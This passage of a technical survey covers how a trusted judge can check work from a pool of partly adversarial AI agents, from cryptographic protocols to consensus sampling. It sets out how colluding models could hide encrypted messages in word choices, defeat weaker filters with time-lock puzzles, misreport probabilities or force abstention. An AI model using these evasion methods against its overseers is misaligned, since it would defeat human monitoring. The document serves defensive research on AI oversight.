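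A proof system relativises if its guarantees still hold when the prover and the judge can both query an oracle, whatever the oracle is. Debate relativises because two agents can narrow their dispute to a real clause, which the expert can judge. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when the oracle's answers are random.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no other method can fill this gap for all computations. For any number of steps t, there is a computation of about t steps that no judge can check with far fewer than t oracle queries. This is true even if the judge can question the prover over many rounds, and even if liars have limited computing power.

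For example, suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if the expert finds every clause fair. One clause, which could be anywhere, is unfair. The liar runs the honest prover's program with the unfair clause marked as fair. The program then sends exactly what it would send for a flawless contract, which is a proof the judge must accept. The judge can detect the lie only by asking the expert about the unfair clause. With 200 questions, the judge has a 2 percent chance of finding it, and needs 9,900 questions for a 99 percent chance. Cryptography does not help, because the liar needs hardly more computing power than an honest prover.

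The proof already includes a trusted judge, and its single prover can stand for a pool that shares everything, so the result applies here.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues get around the theorem by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 expert judgements and ε is 1 percent. The computationally sound version of their protocol, published in July 2026, works like this:

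1. The prover works through the computation and sends a hash of the full list of questions and answers.
2. It gives a succinct argument that it knows a list with this hash, and that the list leads to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks 2/ε positions at random, here 200, and the prover reveals those questions and answers.
4. The judge puts the 200 questions to the expert and accepts the result if all the answers match.

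A false result requires more than 100 wrong answers on the list, and the hash prevents the prover from moving them after the judge picks which positions to check. The chance that 200 checks miss them all is about 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. With 459 checks it is 1 percent, and with 1,375 it is one in a million. A computation with ten million judgements would need no more checks if ε were still 1 percent.

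The protocol saves expert time only if the prover can predict most of the expert's answers without asking. An honest prover whose predictions are right 99.9 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of passing 200 checks and a 63 percent chance of passing 459. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to catch a liar.

Chen and colleagues also have a version that is sound against agents with unlimited computing power. It takes more queries when later questions depend on earlier answers. A single query is enough if the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, as a database can be after suitable encoding. The judge can then query it at one random point, much as in the last step of the sum-check protocol, and the computation does not have to be robust.

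Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every answer would mean little. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This doesn't work when a single item decides the result. Suppose five experts assess each of our program's 4,000 files, giving 20,000 judgements. A liar can hide a backdoored file by changing three of the five judgements of it, so the result is safe against only two wrong answers. Then ε is 0.01 percent and 2/ε is 20,000, so the judge would have to check every judgement.

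The judge also needs a description of the computation, meaning the questions to ask and the rule for combining the answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that nobody knows how to describe in this way.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gets around the theorem without requiring robustness or an honest agent. The oracle signs each answer together with its question. The prover then gives a succinct argument that it holds a complete record of the computation with a valid signature on every answer, so the judge does not have to query the oracle. This suits a database or a laboratory that can sign its results. It doesn't save a human expert any work, because the prover cannot replace a signed answer with a prediction, and the expert still has to give all 10,000 answers.

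### What one honest rival adds

With one honest rival, the judge can settle the same dispute with a single expert judgement, even if the result depends on all 10,000 judgements. The two agents halve the disputed part each round, as they would for the output of a program, so after 14 rounds only one judgement is left for the expert. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a constant number of oracle queries is enough for any computation if its intermediate states are short enough for the judge to read. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the debate for any question that debate can decide, where n is the length of the question.

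In the proof by Barbara and colleagues, the rival defeats the liar by pointing to the unfair clause, which requires finding it. The protocols without an honest agent do not depend on anyone finding a flaw.

If an honest agent can carry out the prover's part, the rest of the pool also cannot block a true claim. As with isolated provers, the judge can test each agent in turn and accept the claim if any passes.

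## Cryptographic protocols with a dishonest majority

The judge cannot test the agents one at a time if the answer depends on information split among them. Suppose ten companies each wrote part of the program, and each agent can read only its own company's security log. The judge wants to know the total number of break-ins, but no company will show its count to anyone else.

Secure multiparty computation addresses this problem. Ideally, the outcome is the same as if the agents had all given their private inputs to a trusted party who announced only the result. Cohen and Lindell explain that cryptographers define a protocol as secure if adversarial parties can do no more harm in it than they could if the agents used such a trusted party.

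### What survives any number of cheaters

Suppose three companies have had 4, 7 and 2 break-ins. Each company's agent splits its number into three random parts that add up to it modulo 100. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two agents.

| | Part for agent 1 | Part for agent 2 | Part for agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 splits 4 | 31 | 82 | 91 |
| Agent 2 splits 7 | 56 | 3 | 48 |
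| Agent 3 splits 2 | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 57 | 4 | 52 |

Each agent announces the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 113, so the total is 13. If agents 1 and 2 collude, they can subtract their own numbers from 13 and find agent 3's, but they could do that even if a trusted party had announced the total.

A liar can spoil the result by announcing a false sum. *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) solved this for every computation, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Each party must prove that its messages follow the protocol, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If most parties are honest, the protocol always produces a result. If half or more are dishonest, the inputs stay private and any result is correct, but the dishonest parties can stop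 the protocol. Stopping it exposes them.

"Correct" here means correct for whatever inputs the parties choose to supply. Goldwasser and Levin, in *Fair Computation of General Functions in Presence of Immoral Majority*, call lying about one's own input "immoral but legal", because no protocol can prevent it. If our ten agents securely compute the majority opinion on whether the program has a backdoor, the seven liars win the vote even when the protocol works correctly.

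### Quitting after seeing the result

In the example with three companies, agent 3 can wait until it hears 57 and 4, work out the total, and then say nothing, so the others never learn it. A protocol is fair if adversarial parties learn the result only when the honest parties do too. Guaranteed output is stronger, since a fair protocol may end with nobody learning the result.

Quitting early can also change the result. Suppose two agents toss a coin by exchanging messages. Agent A sends a sealed random bit, which B cannot read and A cannot change. B replies with a random bit, and A opens the seal. The coin is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. But A knows the outcome before B does. If A wants a 0 and sees a 1, it can refuse to open the seal. If B then tosses a coin of its own, A gets a 0 three times out of four.

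Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol can remove this problem entirely. Suppose the protocol has r rounds, A and B each send one message per round, and honest agents end with the same bit with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then at least one of the agents can bias the other's bit by ε/(4r + 1) or more just by quitting early. If honest agents always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2). With ten rounds that is 1/82, so a cheater can get the result it prefers at least 51.2 percent of the time.

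The proof uses the bit each agent would output if the other quit. Each agent always has such a bit and updates it after every message it receives.

1. Before the first message, the two standby bits are independent. If they are fair, they match half the time.
2. At the end they always match. Ten rounds contain 20 messages, so at least one message must raise the chance of a match by 2.5 percentage points or more.
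3. Suppose A is about to send that message, and wants B to output 0. If A's own standby bit is 0, A sends the message and then quits, which leaves B with its new bit. If A's bit is 1, A quits at once, which leaves B with its old bit.
4. B's new bit matches A's more often than its old bit does, so this strategy pushes B towards 0. The opposite strategy pushes B towards 1. The two biases add up to at least 2.5 points, so one of them is at least 1.25.

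Cleve's exact figure of 1/82 is slightly below 1.25 percent because it also covers protocols whose first standby bits are not fair. In those protocols, a cheater can bias the coin by quitting before the first message.

The theorem extends to larger pools because we can split any pool into two halves and treat each half as one agent. At least one half can then bias the coin if all its members are adversarial. The bound is smaller for a pool because it also depends on the number of agents and channels. However, *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) reports a later result that an adversary can bias any protocol by about 1/√r, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the pool's size grows as a fixed power of r.

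Cleve also described a two-agent protocol that comes fairly close to the limit. The agents toss r coins and take the majority. An agent that quits can spoil only one toss, so the bias is on the order of 1/√r. According to Alon and Omri's *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing with Nearly Three-Quarters Malicious*, Moran, Naor and Segev later reduced the bias to the order of 1/r. Cleve's bound therefore cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

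Cleve's theorem implies that some computations have no fair protocol. One example is finding out whether two agents' private bits differ. If two agents could always do this fairly, they could toss a perfect coin by choosing their bits at random, which the theorem rules out. If one quit and left the other without a result, the quitter would have learned nothing either, so the other could use its own random bit as the toss. Guaranteed output is also impossible for this computation, because a protocol that always gives honest agents the result is automatically fair.

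### Computations that cheaters cannot spoil

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that some interesting computations can be fair without an honest majority. For two decades, most cryptographers had taken Cleve's theorem to rule this out. One of the paper's examples is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

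Suppose wealth comes in six levels. After a preparatory stage, the protocol runs for six rounds, and each agent learns the answer in the round that matches its own level. If A quits before B has the answer, B assumes that A's level is the number of the round in which A quit.

Suppose A's wealth is at level 3 and B's is at level 5. In round 3, A learns that it is not richer than B and quits. B then assumes that A is at level 3 and reaches the same conclusion. A gains nothing by waiting, because B would still conclude that A is not richer if A quit in round 4 or 5, and by round 6 B already has the answer. A can mislead B by quitting before round 3, but A would not know the answer either, and it could have misled B just as well by lying about its wealth. A similar rule protects A if B quits.

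The question "Has any agent found a backdoor?" is another exception. Cohen and Lindell point out that any single agent can force the answer "yes" by submitting "yes". If a fair protocol for this question stops early, the honest agents can therefore answer "yes" without giving the dishonest agents any new power. This guarantees an output however many agents are dishonest, but a judge who cannot check the output has little use for it, because one dishonest agent can make every clean program look suspicious.

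For other computations, Goldwasser and Levin's protocol provides a weaker kind of fairness. It locks the result with a secret, then reveals the secret through a long series of unreliable hints. For an input of 100 bits, each hint is right 51 percent of the time, and each piece of the secret takes a million hints. One hint changes the odds of a guess by only about 4 percent, so a party that quits never knows much more than the others.

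A pool can also obtain a guaranteed output by dividing the work among a series of committees, only the last of which needs an honest majority. In the protocol that Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues present in *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*, the parties encrypt their inputs, the committees compute on the encrypted data, and the final committee decrypts the result. Each earlier committee needs only one honest member, who can post the location of any error on a public board.

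The final committee needs an honest majority because guaranteeing an output conflicts with keeping inputs private. Suppose ten agents hold shares of the decryption key and seven of them may refuse to help. To guarantee an output, any three agents must be able to decrypt the result. But then three of the dishonest agents can also decrypt everyone's private inputs.

### What a trusted judge changes

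Cleve's theorem does not apply to a pool with a judge who tosses the coin and announces the result. The proof needs the agents' standby bits, which they would output if the other side quit, to come into agreement one message at a time, with each message sent by an agent who might quit. The judge's announcement changes both bits at once. If we count the judge as part of one half of the pool, the theorem still implies that one of the halves can cheat, but that may be the half with the judge, and the judge does not cheat.

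The judge can also make other computations fair with little work. The agents run the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, but set it up to encrypt the result so that only the judge can decrypt it. The judge then decrypts the result and announces it to everyone. Dishonest agents can still stop the protocol before the encrypted result is ready, but they have to decide whether to do so without knowing the result.

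A judge can likewise replace the final committee of Bhadauria and colleagues, because that committee's work does not grow with the size of the computation. The judge can also keep the public board, which would otherwise require its own honest majority to build. The companies would have to trust the judge not to decrypt their individual figures.

A judge can be too weak to guarantee fairness. Gordon, Ishai and colleagues (2010) proved in *On complete primitives for fairness* that trusted help limited to very short messages cannot make every computation fair. The judge must also deal with enough of the pool at once. Raghuraman and Yang (2022) proved that when t parties, more than half the pool, are adversarial, help that serves only t parties at a time and keeps no memory between uses is not enough for fairness. In a pool of ten with seven liars, this theorem applies to a judge who meets the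 agents in separate groups of seven and forgets each meeting, but not to one who announces a result to all ten.

Some impossibility proofs include a trusted party that adversarial participants can stop. Cohen and Lindell consider one that gives the result to everyone or to nobody. Access to this party doesn't help guarantee an output, because the adversarial agents can make it return nothing every time. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues consider a party that tosses coins for any group of agents that asks, unless a member of the group objects. An adversarial majority can still noticeably bias the agents' final coin in any protocol that consults this party in only a fixed number of rounds. Neither result applies to a judge who can toss the coin without the agents' permission.

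The judge still cannot force an agent to contribute. If seven agents refuse to report their companies' break-ins, the judge can enter zero for each of them and announce the total for the other three. Cryptographers would count this as a guaranteed output because the protocol produces a result for the inputs it used, even though that result is not the ten-company total the judge wanted.

### Naming a cheater and starting again

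If the judge cannot prevent a refusal, the next best guarantee is to know who refused. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas) defines a protocol with identifiable abort as one that either produces a result or identifies the same cheater to all honest parties. The protocol of Goldreich and colleagues already has this property, because the cheater is whichever party fails to send a message with a valid proof.

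The honest parties can then remove the cheater and run the protocol again, with one of the remaining parties taking over the removed agent's role using a default input. The adversary loses one agent in each failed run, so with t adversarial agents at most t + 1 runs are necessary, which is eight for our pool. Cohen and Lindell proved that this guarantees an output if the protocol is also fair.

If a protocol is unfair, cheaters can bias its result even if they are identified. Suppose our ten agents toss a coin, and the liars see each result before the honest agents do. Whenever the liars dislike a result, one of them quits, the judge removes it, and the pool tosses again. They can do this seven times, so they fail only if all eight tosses go against them, which happens one time in 256. The judge can prevent this by keeping each result sealed until the run is complete, because the liars then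 cannot tell which runs to spoil.

Removing cheaters one at a time is slow in a large pool. With 7,000 adversarial agents among 10,000, it could take 7,001 runs. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues avoid this by handing the computation to a small random committee. If the judge draws 40 agents at random, the chance that all of them are adversarial is less than one in a million. A committee with at least one honest member needs at most 40 runs. The method is simplest for tasks without private inputs, such as tossing a coin. Without a judge, the agents would have to elect the committee through a protocol that limits the adversarial agents' influence.

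Honest agents must also agree on whom to remove. Cohen and Lindell showed that without a way to broadcast messages, identifiable abort is impossible in general once a third of the parties may be adversarial. A judge solves this problem, as with Byzantine agreement, by announcing to everyone which agent to remove.

A judge who only collects the agents' evidence may be unable to tell who cheated. In secret sharing, a dealer splits a secret into shares, and the holders later combine them to recover it. In *Identifying Cheaters without an Honest Majority*, Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu note that when most holders may be dishonest, no scheme can always either recover the secret or publicly identify everyone who altered a share. They settle for telling each honest holder who cheated. An honest holder has an advantage over an outsider because it knows its own share is genuine. The judge can gain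 the same advantage by dealing the shares and keeping a check value for each.

Known protocols that identify a cheater are also substantially less efficient than protocols that stop without naming anyone, according to Cohen, Doerner and colleagues in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*.

### Catching cheaters some of the time

Aumann and Lindell proposed a more efficient alternative in 2007, called covert security. A cheater may succeed, but the honest parties catch it with at least some fixed probability, such as one half. This risk is meant to deter a company with a reputation to protect.

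For example, the judge could ask an agent to prepare ten sealed copies of some data, open nine at random and use the tenth. An agent that corrupts one copy escapes detection one time in ten. That may deter an agent that loses something when the judge expels it, but seven liars working together can tolerate expulsions. If each of them tries once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent. Covert security is therefore a poor defence when a single success is enough, as with installing a backdoor.

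Some consensus protocols let an observer identify culprits after a failure, a property called accountability. Suppose a certificate for a verdict requires signatures from seven of ten agents, and the judge later finds valid certificates for both "clean" and "backdoor". The two certificates contain 14 signatures from ten agents, so at least four agents signed both. Honest agents never do that, so the judge can expel all the double signers, however many agents in the pool are dishonest.

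But the seven liars in our pool can certify a false verdict on their own, so they have no reason to contradict themselves. They can also refuse to sign anything, which leaves no signatures to use against them. Bhadauria and colleagues deal with silence by giving every participant a place on the public board and a round in which to post there, so an empty place shows who failed to send a message.

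### When removal leads to a result

Removing cheaters produces a useful result if the remaining agents can do the whole task. For example, any honest agent can toss a coin or repeat a scan of code that the judge has given to every agent. In such cases, the cheaters can delay the result by at most seven runs.

Expelling agents does not recover information or skills that only they had. After the judge expels seven agents for withholding their security logs, the other three still cannot read those logs. If only the expelled agents had the skill to analyse a certain part of the program, the other three cannot analyse it either. The judge could prevent some of these losses by giving copies of every log to several agents before the work begins, but the companies would lose some privacy. If all ten agents are adversarial, the judge could expel all of them and never get a result.

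An agent can also do poor work without being removed. The protocol can prove that an agent sent the right kind of message on time and computed it correctly from its chosen input, but not that the agent searched the log carefully before choosing that input. A liar that reports "no break-ins found" in every run never breaks a rule, so the judge has no grounds to expel it.

Strict rules can remove honest agents too. Suppose the judge expels every agent that misses a deadline, and each honest agent misses 5 percent of deadlines because of technical faults. With one deadline per run, an honest agent has a 34 percent chance of being expelled within eight runs. The chance that all three honest agents have been expelled by then is about 4 percent. Allowing one late message per agent would cut the risk to each honest agent to about 6 percent, but it would let each liar spoil one extra run before the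 judge removes it.

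## Outputs the judge cannot check: sampling where models agree

An agent can follow every rule of a protocol and still give the judge a harmful output. The danger is greatest when the judge asks the pool to write something, such as a program or an email, rather than answer a question. The result may look excellent but contain a hidden message or a deliberate security flaw that the judge cannot find.

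### Messages that leave no trace

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "glad" and "happy" are equally likely at some point. A dishonest model can pick "glad" to send a 0 and "happy" to send a 1. If it encrypts its message first, the bits look random, so it picks each word half the time, just as an honest model would. Only someone with the key can detect the message or read it.

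Zamir (2024), in *Excuse me, sir?*, developed a practical method for hiding messages in a language model's output. In one example, a user asks for an anonymous email begging a professor for an easy exam, and the email secretly encodes the user's initials. Zamir proved that no polynomial-time test can detect the message without the key, provided that pseudorandom functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The text must also involve enough random choices, because a model that can give only one answer cannot hide a message in it.

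*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the inspector has limited computing power. Its method leaves the probability of every output unchanged, so no analysis of the output can reveal the message. The sender and receiver must share a secret key and know the model's probabilities. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the method is slow with large vocabularies and sometimes garbles bits, but neither weakness helps an inspector.

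Rewording a text often destroys a hidden message. However, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites methods that tie the message to the text's meaning, so that nobody can remove the message without changing the meaning.

For flaws in code, they cite Fred Cohen's 1980s argument about computer viruses, which *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out. Suppose a program D could always decide correctly whether any given program is a virus. Somebody could then write a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if D classifies it as harmless. D would be wrong either way, so no such D exists.

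This theorem only rules out a test that is right about every program. A judge willing to turn away some harmless programs can reject any program that comes without a proof that it meets its specification. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

### Filters with less computing power

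*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

For example, a puzzle might ask for the result of squaring 2 ten times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. A solver has to do the squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Ten squarings give 2 to the power 1,024, and the maker can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings, and cryptographers assume that extra computers do not speed up the solver's work.

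In the proofs, harmful content is encrypted with a puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted content then replace the random numbers used to choose the words, and the resulting text looks ordinary. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this text from a harmless one.

For input filters, the theorem applies only if the filter takes substantially less computation to run than the model it guards, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) stress. The result for output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it assumes that neither the filter nor the model can query the measure of harm, and that computing this measure allows enough time to solve a puzzle that the filter cannot solve. A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), therefore concludes that output filters fail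 if they have less computing power than the environment that receives the output.

Both results apply to a trusted judge, because the filter in the proofs is trusted to follow its rules. They show that no weak filter works for every possible model, but not that real models hide harm in this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived.

### Comparing probabilities instead of inspecting

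Kalai and colleagues avoid these limits by not having the judge inspect the output. Suppose two models, one of them honest, independently write the same long text. The judge has good reason to trust that text, because an honest model would rarely write anything harmful. Exact matches almost never happen, so the judge instead checks whether the other models were about as likely to write the text as the model that wrote it.

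Here, a model counts as honest if it rarely produces harmful output. It doesn't have to detect harm in other models' output, so this standard is easier to meet than the one for the disputes in earlier sections.

The procedure, called consensus sampling, uses n models. The judge chooses s, the number of models it assumes are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

1. The judge picks one of the n models at random and has it write a text.
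2. The judge calculates how likely each of the n models was to write exactly that text.
3. It averages the s smallest of these probabilities and divides the result by the average of all n.
4. It accepts the text with a probability equal to this ratio, which is never more than 1.
5. If it rejects the text, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains.

Suppose n = 5 and s = 2, and the five models give a short text probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.010. The two smallest average 0.0015 and all five average 0.004, so the judge accepts the text with probability 0.0015/0.004, or 37.5 percent. Now suppose three adversarial models each give a harmful text a probability of 0.01, while the two honest ones each give it one in a billion. The judge then accepts the text with a probability of about one in six million.

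### Why the risk stays low

The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its chance of producing a harmful output. The proof uses f(y), the average probability that the n models give to a text y, and g(y), the average of the s smallest of those probabilities.

In any one round, the judge draws y with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). The chance that the round ends with y as the output is therefore

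f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

Since g(y) averages the s smallest probabilities, it cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. If we sum over all harmful texts, the chance that a round produces one is at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the chance that any of them produces a harmful text is at most R times that average.

With n = 5, s = 2, R = 10 and two safe models that each have a risk of one in a million, the chance of a harmful output is at most one in 100,000. The other three models can be adversarial and collude in any way. The judge doesn't need a list of harmful texts, because the proof holds for every possible list.

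The judge must set s no higher than the number of safe models. If it sets s = 3 when only two are safe, the third may write harmful text every time. The average risk of the safest three is then about one third, and a bound of ten times that is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Setting s = 1 is the most cautious choice and requires only one safe model.

The procedure also limits hidden messages. Kalai and colleagues show that adversarial models have no more influence over each output than if they could choose one of R texts written by the safe models, or choose abstention. With R = 10, they have 11 options, so each output can carry at most about 3.5 bits. Leaking a 67-bit secret, about the size of a 20-digit number, would take at least 20 outputs. The risk of harm also adds up across outputs. If each request carries a risk of one in 100,000, the risk over 10,000 requests can be as much as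 10 percent.

All of this assumes the judge knows the true probabilities. Suppose the three adversarial models always write the same harmful text but report the same tiny probability for it as the honest models do. The five reported numbers are equal, the ratio is 1, and the judge accepts the text the first time it comes up. To prevent this, the judge can run the models itself and draw every word at random from the probabilities they calculate. It also has to restore each model's saved state, so the model cannot calculate different probabilities when the judge checks a text. Because the judge draws the words, a model also cannot send a message by choosing between "glad" and "happy".

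### How adversarial models force abstention

The three adversarial models in this example can hardly get a harmful text past the judge, but they can stop the judge from getting any text at all. They do this by giving zero probability to everything the two safe models might write.

At least two adversarial models give zero probability to any text a safe model writes, and both safe models give zero to any text an adversarial model writes. The two smallest probabilities are therefore always zero, so the judge rejects every text and abstains. (Most language models give every text a probability slightly above zero, but a small enough probability has practically the same effect.) The same strategy works whenever there are at least as many adversarial models as safe ones.

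Kalai and colleagues also proved that a different procedure would not help. When the models behave like this, any text the judge could output has zero probability under at least two of them, and those two may be the safe ones. The judge would then release text that no safe model would ever write, so no multiple of the safe models' risk could limit the danger. The proof includes a trusted judge, but assumes that the judge cannot recognise harm by reading the text.

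The judge can get an output if the safe models outnumber the adversarial ones and sometimes write the same things. With three models and s = 2, a single adversarial model can supply only one zero, so the other of the two smallest probabilities comes from a safe model. How often the judge accepts then depends on the overlap between the two safe models, which is the smaller of their two probabilities for each text, summed over all texts. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never write the same thing. If it is 0.2, each round succeeds at least 10 percent of the time, so the judge abstains at most 35 percent of the time with R = 10 and at most 1 percent with R = 44.

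The judge can therefore be safe without a majority of safe models, but it needs a majority to get an output reliably. The tradeoff is exactly the same as with signatures. In a pool of ten, setting s = 3 protects the judge against seven adversarial models, but lets any three models block every output.

### Safe models that rarely agree

Even safe models may overlap very little when they write long texts. Suppose a text has 1,000 places where either of two words would fit, and at each place one model picks the first word 60 percent of the time and the other picks it 40 percent of the time. Even this small difference reduces the overlap over the whole text to less than two in ten billion. If a third, adversarial model assigns zero probability to everything they write, a judge with s = 2 needs about 12 billion rounds on average to get an output. Multiplying a risk of one in a million by 12 billion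 gives a bound far above 1, which guarantees nothing.

Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, and cite earlier experiments on copyright protection in which even language models with the same kind of training overlapped very little. Short answers are more promising. On a yes-or-no question, for example, two models overlap whenever they tend to agree. For longer texts, one suggestion is to have a small, trusted model write while larger models supply short hints and check the result. Training all the models to write alike would also help, but it might give them the same flaws.

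One test of the procedure used images from Janus-Pro-7B, which generates a picture piece by piece, as a language model generates words. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures. Choosing a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with R = 1, 10 percent with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

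This was an easy test. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The adversarial source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it as conspicuous as possible. The formula predicts that the judge accepts half the time in each round, and so abstains 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent of the time for R = 1 to 4. The results are consistent with this, given how few prompts there were. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when safe models overlap, but doesn't show how often they would.

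### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains and assumes that most of the models are safe. After R rejections, the judge keeps up to s of the rejected texts, choosing those with the highest acceptance ratios. It scores each text by adding up the n − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the text with the highest score.

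This weakens the guarantee. The bound on the risk gains a term equal to the chance that all R rounds fail multiplied by the chance that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible, which is true only if the safe models overlap enough. If they hardly overlap, nearly every run reaches the final choice with all the ratios close to zero. Adversarial models that give a harmful text a probability of 1 will then win if the judge kept that text. The original procedure would abstain in this situation.

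The paper compared the two procedures on simulated pools:

| | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unsafe minority | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Reliable version, unsafe minority | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Original, with collusion | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Reliable version, with collusion | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The paper reports the first and last columns, and the middle one is the remainder. The new version gives far more answers, and a larger share of them come from safe models. But it returns an answer from an unsafe model about twice as often, which is worse for a judge who can safely abstain. These figures show only whether a safe or unsafe model wrote each answer. An unsafe model may write something harmless, and the original procedure deliberately accepts such texts if the safe models might have written them too.

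The paper also suggests a variant for models whose probabilities the judge cannot see, which is common with commercial services. Each model would score every text instead. This variant loses the original guarantee, because adversarial models could give their own harmful text the same low score that honest models give it, just as they could misreport a probability.

### Combining components when some may be broken

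Cryptographers face a similar problem when they have several methods for the same task and don't know which are secure. A robust combiner merges them into one method that is secure as long as enough of the originals are. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) examines which tasks allow this.

For some tasks, one sound component is enough to make the combined output safe. Kalai and colleagues cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator that turned out to contain a backdoor. A user could have run it alongside a second generator with an independent starting value, and output a 1 wherever their bits differed and a 0 wherever they matched. An attacker who could predict only one generator could not have predicted the result.

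Oblivious transfer is harder. A sender has two messages and a receiver wants one of them. The sender must not learn which one, and the receiver must not learn the other. Suppose they have two methods for doing this, one of which may be broken. The sender can split each message into two parts and send one part by each method, so that one broken method does not reveal the unwanted message. But the receiver then has to make the same choice in both methods, and either could reveal that choice to the sender.

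According to *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer*, Harnik and colleagues constructed a combiner that works if two of three methods are secure, and showed that a certain general type of combiner cannot work if only one of two methods is secure. In *OT-Combiners via Secure Computation*, Harnik, Ishai and colleagues later used secure computation protocols to build combiners for larger numbers of methods, some of them faulty.

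The impossibility result for oblivious transfer does not apply to a pool with a trusted judge if both sides are willing to confide in the judge. The judge can take both messages from the sender, ask the receiver which one it wants, and pass on only that one.

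## How the judge's errors and limited time weaken the guarantees

Most of the procedures so far end with the judge deciding something small, such as whether one step of a program is correct or one clause of a contract is fair. The proofs assume that the judge gets this decision right. In formal work on debate, this is often true by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theorems treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The theorems guarantee that the verdict agrees with those judgements, which helps little if the human cannot recognise a backdoor.

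### One wrong decision in a hundred

Suppose 64 agents give 64 different answers, only one agent is honest, and the judge decides each dispute wrongly with probability δ = 1 percent. If the winner of each match stays on to face the next agent, and the honest agent plays first, it has to win 63 matches, which happens with probability 0.99⁶³, or about 0.53. In a knockout bracket it has to win only six, which happens with probability 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. The judge decides 63 matches either way, but in the bracket 57 of them are between two liars, so a wrong decision there cannot eliminate the honest agent.

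A bracket helps less with a yes-or-no question, because liars can give the same answer as the honest agent and then lose on purpose. Suppose the pool splits 32 to 32, and the 31 liars on the honest side all do this in their first match. If the honest agent wins its own first match, it faces the 31 remaining opponents alone. The judge can't drop any of them without a match, since any one of them might be the honest agent. The honest agent therefore has to win 32 matches in total, and its chance of surviving is 0.72.

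Multiplying the probabilities like this assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If they are, repeating each judgment removes most of them. A judge who decides every match three separate times and takes the majority verdict is wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 matches. The honest agent then survives 63 matches with probability 0.98.

The random protocol of Li and colleagues badly needs this kind of repair because a single loss is enough to reject a claim. In the earlier example with 4,700 debates, a judge with a 1 percent error rate would wrongly rule against an honest defender about 47 times, so the protocol would reject nearly every true claim. If the errors are independent, the judge can re-examine each loss and count it only if two fresh decisions confirm it. That takes about 48 extra decisions and cuts the chance of rejecting a true claim to about 0.5 percent.

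Doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human answers also relies on independence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes its model, in which answers are independent even when the judge repeats a question. To settle one disputed probability, the judge averages 192d² log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how much small errors change the conclusion. For K = 1, this is at least about 20 million answers. The constants in such proofs are often loose, so a practical version might need far fewer. However, averaging more answers doesn't correct a mistake that most people make.

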